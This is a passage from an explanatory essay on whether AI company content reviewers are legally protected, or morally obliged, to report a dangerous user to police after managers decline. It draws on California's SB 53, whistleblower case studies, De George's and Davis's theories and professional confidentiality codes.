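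Legislators removed contractors from SB 53's protections shortly before passing the bill. The Assembly committee's analysis attributes this and several other changes to opponents' concerns. Section 1102.5 doesn't cover contractors either. LawAI suggests that someone who works full-time for one company on a long contract might persuade a court that she is legally an employee. This is easier in California than in most states, because California law generally presumes that a worker is an employee unless the company proves otherwise.

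Many content reviewers are employed by outsourcing firms, so section 1102.5 would prohibit those firms from firing them for a protected report. The AI company could still ask the firm to take a reviewer off the work. To bring a claim against the AI company under section 1102.5, she would have to argue that it was also her employer.

Calling a journalist is a poor response to an attack that may be hours away. An employee might reasonably approach one about a pattern of refused referrals, and could do so without naming any user. California's statutes don't protect employees who go to the press. LawAI notes that SB 53 doesn't explicitly protect public disclosure even when danger is imminent, and the emergency exception in federal privacy law doesn't extend to the press.

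Katyal (2026), in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a law review article first published in 2019, gives the example of Christopher Wylie, who risked liability for breaking non-disclosure agreements when he told newspapers how the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had harvested about 50 million Facebook profiles. Federal inquiries followed.

The EU directive protects public disclosure in limited circumstances. These include cases where the whistleblower reported to the authorities and they took no appropriate action in time, normally three months, and cases where she reasonably believes the breach may pose an imminent danger to the public.

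| Law | Employee calls the police | Contractor calls the police | Employee tells a journalist |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Not protected, because the danger doesn't qualify | Not protected | Not protected |
| Section 1102.5 | Protected if she reasonably believes someone has broken state or federal law | Protected only against a firm that employs her | Not protected |
| Federal bill (not yet law) | Arguable, especially if she calls the FBI | Arguable under the June 2026 amendment | Not among the disclosures its sponsors describe |
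| EU directive | Only for a breach of EU law that it covers, reported to a suitable authority | Same as an employee | Only for such a breach, and in limited circumstances |
| Canada's Criminal Code | Not protected, because the suspect is a user | Not protected | Not protected |

### What happened to thirty earlier whistleblowers

Employees deciding whether to report will also want to know what usually happens to people who do. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (March 2026), Beri and Baker examined 30 cases from 1978 to 2020 in 15 industries to work out how a government office for AI whistleblowers should operate. They drew the cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American advocacy group. They spent about 90 to 180 minutes on each, using interviews, news reports and academic work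 to fill in 58 fields about the person, the organisation, the wrongdoing, the motives and the outcome. Where evidence was missing they gave a range, so they put the share who suffered retaliation at 57–67 percent because 17 people definitely did and another three may have.

| Finding | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| Worked for the organisation responsible | At least 90% |
| Had a moral motive, at least in part | At least 87% |
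| Had a financial motive | 27% |
| Sought anonymity | 13% |
| Suffered retaliation | 57–67% |
| Suffered harm to their career | 43–57% |
| Made their first report outside the organisation | 50% |
| Made their last report outside the organisation | At least 83% |

Financial rewards seem to have mattered little in these cases, but only four of the whistleblowers used a legal process that could have paid them. Beri and Baker therefore rely more on experiments and on the SEC, which pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties that result from their reports. They recommend similar or higher shares for AI employees, who have lucrative careers to lose. The SEC's range would give $100,000 to $300,000 of SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million, much less than the nearly $2 million in equity that Daniel Kokotajlo was prepared to give up at OpenAI. The overruled reviewer would get nothing, because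 the company has broken no law and would pay no penalty.

Four people sought anonymity, and two of them later lost it. Beri and Baker think the number is low partly because they used famous cases, in which the person's name is often part of the story, and partly because stress clouded people's judgement. They want the office to accept anonymous reports through a lawyer or an online platform. As with internal appeals, anonymity would do little to protect the overruled reviewer, whose managers know who argued for calling the police.

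The advice on staffing draws more on the SEC's experience than on the 30 cases. The SEC received about 24,980 tips in the 2024 financial year, and critics say only 30 to 50 people sort them. That would be 500 to 830 tips per person, or two or three every working day. An office with the same workload couldn't be relied on to handle a warning of harm expected the next morning.

Beri and Baker also want the office to include a body that advises people before they report. In an earlier study they cite, 13 of 26 whistleblowers in the pharmaceutical industry had stress-related health problems. An adviser could tell the reviewer in a few minutes that the FBI is safer to report to than a foreign police force, which she is unlikely to work out for herself during an emergency.

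The sample describes famous whistleblowers much better than it predicts what an AI employee will experience. It includes only people whose reports succeeded, so it can't show whether rewards or anonymity make success more likely. It is also so small that, even if the 30 people had been randomly sampled from all whistleblowers, the true share seeking anonymity could easily be anywhere from 4 to 31 percent. The cases are mostly American, and 43 percent involved government bodies, whose staff have different legal protections.

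The finding on retaliation probably carries over best to AI companies, since managers in any industry can punish a subordinate who embarrasses them. The findings on timing carry over least well. In 80 percent of the cases the wrongdoing was continuing, typically for about three years, and many people took months to make their first report. That is similar to the situation of a tester who discovers that a company keeps skipping safety evaluations, but very different from that of a reviewer who has one evening to decide whether a stranger's threat is serious.

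### How far the protection should extend

Advocates of broader protection argue that employees see the dangers first and that many of those dangers aren't illegal. Sayidali and colleagues favour protecting reports of any "substantial and specific" danger, a standard that has covered federal employees for decades and that courts have not limited to catastrophes. SB 53's test is much harder to meet. LawAI worries that it will discourage reporting, because employees can rarely calculate whether a new kind of risk could kill more than 50 people in a single incident. By contrast, New York's general whistleblower law covers significant harm to even one person.

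Lowering the number of deaths required wouldn't be enough to protect the reviewer, though. New York's law covers dangers from an employer's own activities, policies or practices, and a company can argue that the danger comes from the user. She needs a law that also covers a company's failure to respond to a serious danger it has discovered, as the federal bill would.

Users have good reason to object to a broad law. They confide in chatbots, and it would protect any reviewer who sent a conversation to the police against the advice of more experienced colleagues. A narrower law could cover only threats to life, only reports to law enforcement, and only as much of the conversation as officers need. Employees who leaked chats out of curiosity or malice, or for any other reason, would remain liable. The Center for Democracy & Technology, which campaigns for digital privacy, and 21 other groups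 signed a letter supporting the federal bill, according to Capitol Releases. This suggests privacy advocates can accept stronger whistleblower protection, although the signatories may not have been thinking about users' conversations.

Companies also worry about trade secrets. Katyal argues that secrecy around proprietary software often keeps outsiders from discovering the harm the software does, and proposes whistleblower protection as one way around this. California's SB 53 tries to accommodate both sides by exempting employees' reports from the public records law and requiring officials to "strongly consider" trade secrets before passing a report to other parts of government. The trade secret concern has little force when a report is about a threat against a school, because the police need information about the user, not the model.

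The most serious objection is that more reviewers would report harmless people. Beri and Baker answer a similar worry about rewards by arguing that false reports do little damage as long as the office rejects them before penalising anyone. That argument works for a regulator that investigates for months before issuing a fine, but a mistaken call to the police can do harm within the hour, because officers may arrive armed before anyone has checked the facts.

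The number of extra reports would probably be small. OpenAI made over 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026, or about 800 a year at that rate. If a company of that size had 50 reviewers, and each reported one case a year to the police after managers had decided not to, the total would rise by about 6 percent. Those cases would be weaker than average, since other trained people had already reviewed them and disagreed. A law could reduce the danger by protecting a reviewer only if she tells the police that the company's own investigators reached a different conclusion, so that officers know to make enquiries before they visit anyone's home.

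## When an employee ought to report against the company's decision

The law may not protect a reviewer who calls the police after her managers have refused to, but she could still have a moral duty to call. The philosophers Richard De George and Michael Davis developed the best-known accounts of when an employee has such a duty. Their accounts can lead to different conclusions about whether the OpenAI staff who wanted to report the Tumbler Ridge user in June 2025 had a duty to do so.

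### De George's conditions

De George was writing about engineers who know that their company's product is dangerous. Lee, in *DeGeorge's Conditions*, reproduces the original wording. Employees may go public if:

- the product will do "serious and considerable" harm
- they have told their superiors
- they have then exhausted the channels inside the company, including the board

Going public becomes a duty if two more things are true:

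- they have documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer that they are right and the company is wrong
- they have strong evidence that going public will prevent the harm

Many business ethicists think whistleblowing needs this much justification because employees owe their company loyalty, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Business Ethics*. Others think employees exchange labour for money and owe no loyalty. Even if employees owe no loyalty, a reviewer still has to justify revealing what a user wrote in private.

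### Applying them to June 2025

A fair assessment has to leave out the attack, the second account and everything else that came later. The reviewers had several days of messages about gun violence, and perhaps an earlier conversation if they looked for it.

The possible harm was extremely serious, but nobody could be certain that this user would kill. If De George's first condition requires certainty, almost no threat by a user will meet it. It makes more sense to weigh the harm by its probability. Suppose a reviewer thought there was a 2 percent chance of an attack that would kill five people, and that police would stop half of such attacks. A call would save 0.02 × 5 × 0.5 = 0.05 lives on average, or one life for every 20 calls. That is a strong reason to call, even though nearly all the users reported would be harmless. If the chance of an attack were 0.02 percent, it would take 2,000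 calls to save one life, and the police visits might do more harm than good.

The condition also concerns harm done by a product. The version in the Ethics Centre's *Corporate whistleblowing* includes harm from a company's policy, but a policy of not calling the police fails to prevent a shooting rather than causing one. De George's account fits better if ChatGPT had already helped the user plan the shooting.

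Some employees urged senior managers to call the police. It isn't publicly known whether any of them then tried OpenAI's hotline or asked to reach the board's safety committee, both of which already existed. An employee who thought the user was dangerous but unlikely to attack soon had time to try these steps, though one who expected an attack that weekend could reasonably have skipped them.

In *Repercussions and responsibility*, Kenyon objects that such conditions treat all whistleblowers alike, even though people with less power at work are likely to suffer more for speaking up. Kenyon would make the duty stronger for people with more privilege, so a senior investigator would have a stronger duty than a contractor whose visa depends on the job. But the contractor may be the one who has read the messages, so her duty might be to persuade the investigator to report.

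The two conditions for a duty are harder to meet. An impartial observer couldn't have been sure from the messages that the user would attack, though they might have seen reason for police to check on her. The reviewers also had no strong evidence that calling the police would work, because they didn't know that officers had visited her home or had held the family's guns.

De George's last condition seems too strict for a private call to the police, which exposes the user to a few officers rather than the public. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2022) notes that disclosure through the media raises more ethical questions than other ways of reporting wrongdoing. A reasonable chance of preventing a killing should be enough to justify the less drastic step of calling the police.

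### Davis's complicity theory

Davis (1996), in *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing*, argued that the standard theory, which is largely De George's, doesn't fit what we know about whistleblowers. Kline (2006), in *On complicity theory*, calls the three problems burden, missing harm and failure. We usually have a duty to prevent harm only when doing so requires little sacrifice, but whistleblowers often sacrifice a great deal. Many of them reveal wrongs, such as cheating, that injure nobody. They also often fail to prevent the harm, so a duty that depends on likely success would seldom arise.

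Davis instead derives the duty "from complicity in wrongdoing rather than from the ability to prevent harm", as quoted in Oxford University Press' *Whistleblowing*. In Kenyon's summary, the duty to blow the whistle applies to an employee who joined the organisation voluntarily and learned of the wrong through her work there. She must also have a justified and true belief that the organisation is acting wrongly, and another that her own involvement contributes to a problem likely to continue unless she reports it.

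The reviewers learned of the danger through their work, and presumably took their jobs voluntarily. It is less clear that OpenAI's decision was a serious wrong. An honest mistake about a hard case might not be one, but refusing to report in order to protect the company's reputation, as the families allege OpenAI did, would be. The managers' motives could therefore decide whether the reviewers ought to have reported under Davis's account, but De George's conditions don't depend on those motives.

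The reviewers also probably didn't contribute to the decision. According to *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a summary of work by two philosophers, complicity requires an act that potentially contributes to someone else's wrong, so tacit assent is shady but not complicit. A reviewer who argued for a call and lost hasn't contributed to the company's silence, though one who wrote a note playing down the threat may have. Other philosophers think silence can make someone complicit if they had an obligation to speak. That would count against any of the dozen who had doubts and kept quiet, but not against those who objected.

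Beri and Baker provide some evidence against Davis's view that whistleblowers are "deeply involved" in what they reveal. Nearly all the whistleblowers in their 30 cases were insiders, but only 20 to 33 percent were complicit. Davis may have meant a looser kind of involvement.

Kline defends the standard theory, arguing that Davis misread it or its model cases. He adds that complicity can't explain why governments and the public protect whistleblowers even when their reports badly damage a company. This objection is persuasive in the reviewer's case because the main reason to call the police is to protect possible victims, not to keep her conscience clear.

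The table shows where the two accounts come apart, assuming that their other conditions are met.

| Situation | De George | Davis | Missing fact about June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police would probably do nothing | Permission, but no duty | Duty possible | How the RCMP would have responded |
| Managers made an honest mistake | Duty possible | Probably no duty | Why the managers refused |
| An employee knows of the case but had no part in it | Duty possible | No duty | What each of the dozen did |
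| The reviewer has left the company | Duty possible | No duty, because the theory covers only current insiders | Whether any of them left before the attack |

On the known facts, an employee who had tried the hotline and then called the police would probably have acted rightly, though neither account clearly required doing so. Those who argued for a referral did much of what anyone could ask of them, although taking the case to the hotline would have been a fairly easy next step.

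### The duty to rescue when a dozen people know

Someone who sees a child drowning in a shallow pond should wade in, even if it ruins her clothes. She has this duty to rescue regardless of her job or any complicity, but it doesn't require huge sacrifices. OpenAI could have called the police using only some staff time, while an employee who called might have lost her career. The duty therefore falls first on the company. If the company refuses, an employee has more reason to act, but also a better excuse for not acting. Several employees could reduce the risk to each of them by reporting together, since a company would find it harder to fire six people than one.

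When many people know about an emergency, each may wait for someone else to act. In a 1968 experiment, the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané had students overhear what sounded like a seizure. Of those who thought they were the only listener, 85 percent reported it before it ended, compared with 31 percent of those who thought four others could hear. OpenAI's employees had discussed the user together, so they were less likely to assume that a colleague had quietly called the authorities. They may instead have felt that responsibility had passed to the managers.

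If one call could save a life, each of the twelve reviewers had a full reason to make it until somebody did, even though they shared the responsibility. But mistaken reports are more likely when any reviewer may act alone. If each of the twelve had an independent 5 percent chance of wrongly deciding to report a harmless user, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46 percent. A reviewer should therefore doubt her judgement more if all her colleagues disagree than if half of them agree. So it matters a great deal how many of the dozen wanted to call the police, but nobody has published the number.

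### Confidentiality in other professions

Calling the police about a user may not be whistleblowing in the usual sense, because the report is about the user and not the company. *Whistleblowing and the machine* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction for AI agents, reserving the term for disclosures about an agent's producer and treating disclosures about its user as possible exceptions to confidentiality. The distinction also suits human reviewers, for whom reporting conflicts more with the user's trust than with loyalty to an employer. Several American professions have rules about such conflicts.

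| Code | Required or permitted | When |
|---|---|---|
| American Medical Association (doctors) | Permitted | A patient will probably inflict serious physical harm on an identifiable person |
| American Psychological Association | Permitted where the law allows | To protect the client or others from harm |
| American Bar Association (lawyers; model rule) | Permitted | To prevent reasonably certain death or substantial bodily harm |
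| National Society of Professional Engineers | Required | Someone overrules the engineer's judgement in a way that endangers life or property |

A lawyer with the reviewers' evidence couldn't have called the police, because death was far from reasonably certain. A doctor would have needed an identifiable victim. A psychologist would have had more freedom, and an engineer overruled about a danger to life would have had to notify an appropriate authority. Carper, discussing an engineering case, says the American Society of Civil Engineers requires members to report unsafe conditions even if the client objects. NSPE, the engineers' society in the table, has distinguished an engineer's complaint about poor plans and wasted public money from one about danger to the public.

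Engineers probably have a stricter duty to report than psychologists because reporting an unsafe bridge doesn't break anyone's confidence. A content reviewer shares features of both jobs. She judges people, as a psychologist does, but she works on a product, as an engineer does, and nobody chose to confide in her.

These codes were also written for professionals with training and independence that reviewers may lack. A psychologist has met the client, can ask questions, and can explain the limits of confidentiality at the start, but OpenAI had not yet published its rule on police referrals in June 2025. A doctor who breaks confidence makes the decision personally and answers to a licensing board, which can also clear the doctor of wrongdoing. A reviewer has no comparable body, and her employer made the promises she applies.

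It would be unfair to give reviewers a psychologist's duty without a psychologist's training or authority. A company could instead hire qualified threat assessors and allow any of them to make a referral that managers can't veto. The assessors would still need to consider who receives the referral. Delmas (2014) argues that citizens' duty to report crime is much narrower than governments claim and depends partly on whether the state is reliable. A reviewer has much less reason to report a teenager to a police force known for torture than to the RCMP.

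### How hindsight affects the verdict

People judge a decision more harshly when they know it ended badly. In 1991, Robert Caplan and two colleagues gave 112 anaesthetists descriptions of cases in which a patient had been injured. Each case had two versions that described the same care, but the injury was temporary in one and permanent in the other. The anaesthetists rated the care appropriate 31 percentage points less often when the injury was permanent.

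Anyone who has heard of the Tumbler Ridge attack will probably judge OpenAI's managers with hindsight. But the employees who wanted to call the police formed their view before the attack, so hindsight can't explain it. Their dissent shows that a reasonable person could have favoured calling the police in June 2025, though not that it was unreasonable to decide against it.

One way to check for hindsight bias is to imagine that the user had turned out to be a novelist and a reviewer had called the police anyway. Someone who would condemn that reviewer for leaking private messages can't fairly condemn her colleagues for staying silent on the same evidence.

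### After a threat has gone unreported

Davis tested the complicity theory on the case of Roger Boisjoly, an engineer who had argued against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. Managers overruled him, and the shuttle broke apart, killing seven astronauts. Boisjoly then testified to the presidential commission that investigated the disaster. His testimony couldn't save the astronauts, so it is harder to justify as a way of preventing harm, although an accurate account might prevent another accident. Complicity justifies it more directly, because an engineer who stayed silent would have helped the company give a false account of work he had taken part in.

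OpenAI's employees were in a similar position after Tumbler Ridge, when the company's letter to the Canadian government left out their debate. An incomplete account isn't always misleading, but an employee who knows that investigators are relying on a false impression should correct it, even if she had no duty to call the police earlier.

The company has a greater duty because it holds the evidence. It should immediately preserve the full conversations, the software's flags, the reviewers' notes and the threshold in force at the time, including anything that supports the staff who disagreed. Investigators need these records to tell whether a decision was careless or merely unlucky. In *Tarasoff*, a superior allegedly ordered the destruction of a therapist's notes before the killing.

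Victims and their families should hear what the company knew, who decided and why, preferably from the company and before they read it in the news. Hospitals in England have had a similar legal duty since 2014 to tell patients about serious safety incidents and apologise. Police may have good reasons to delay some details, and other people's names may need to stay private, but neither justifies hiding that staff had considered a warning. British Columbia's Apology Act of 2006 stops courts there from treating an apology as an admission of fault, so fear of lawsuits is a weaker excuse for withholding one there than in many places, although a court in California might not apply the Act.

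The company should also look for similar cases while a warning could still help, starting with those in which staff objected to a decision not to call the police. Reviewers may remember cases a search would miss. A reviewer who argued unsuccessfully for reporting another user should ask the company to reopen that case, which would be far less risky than calling the police herself.
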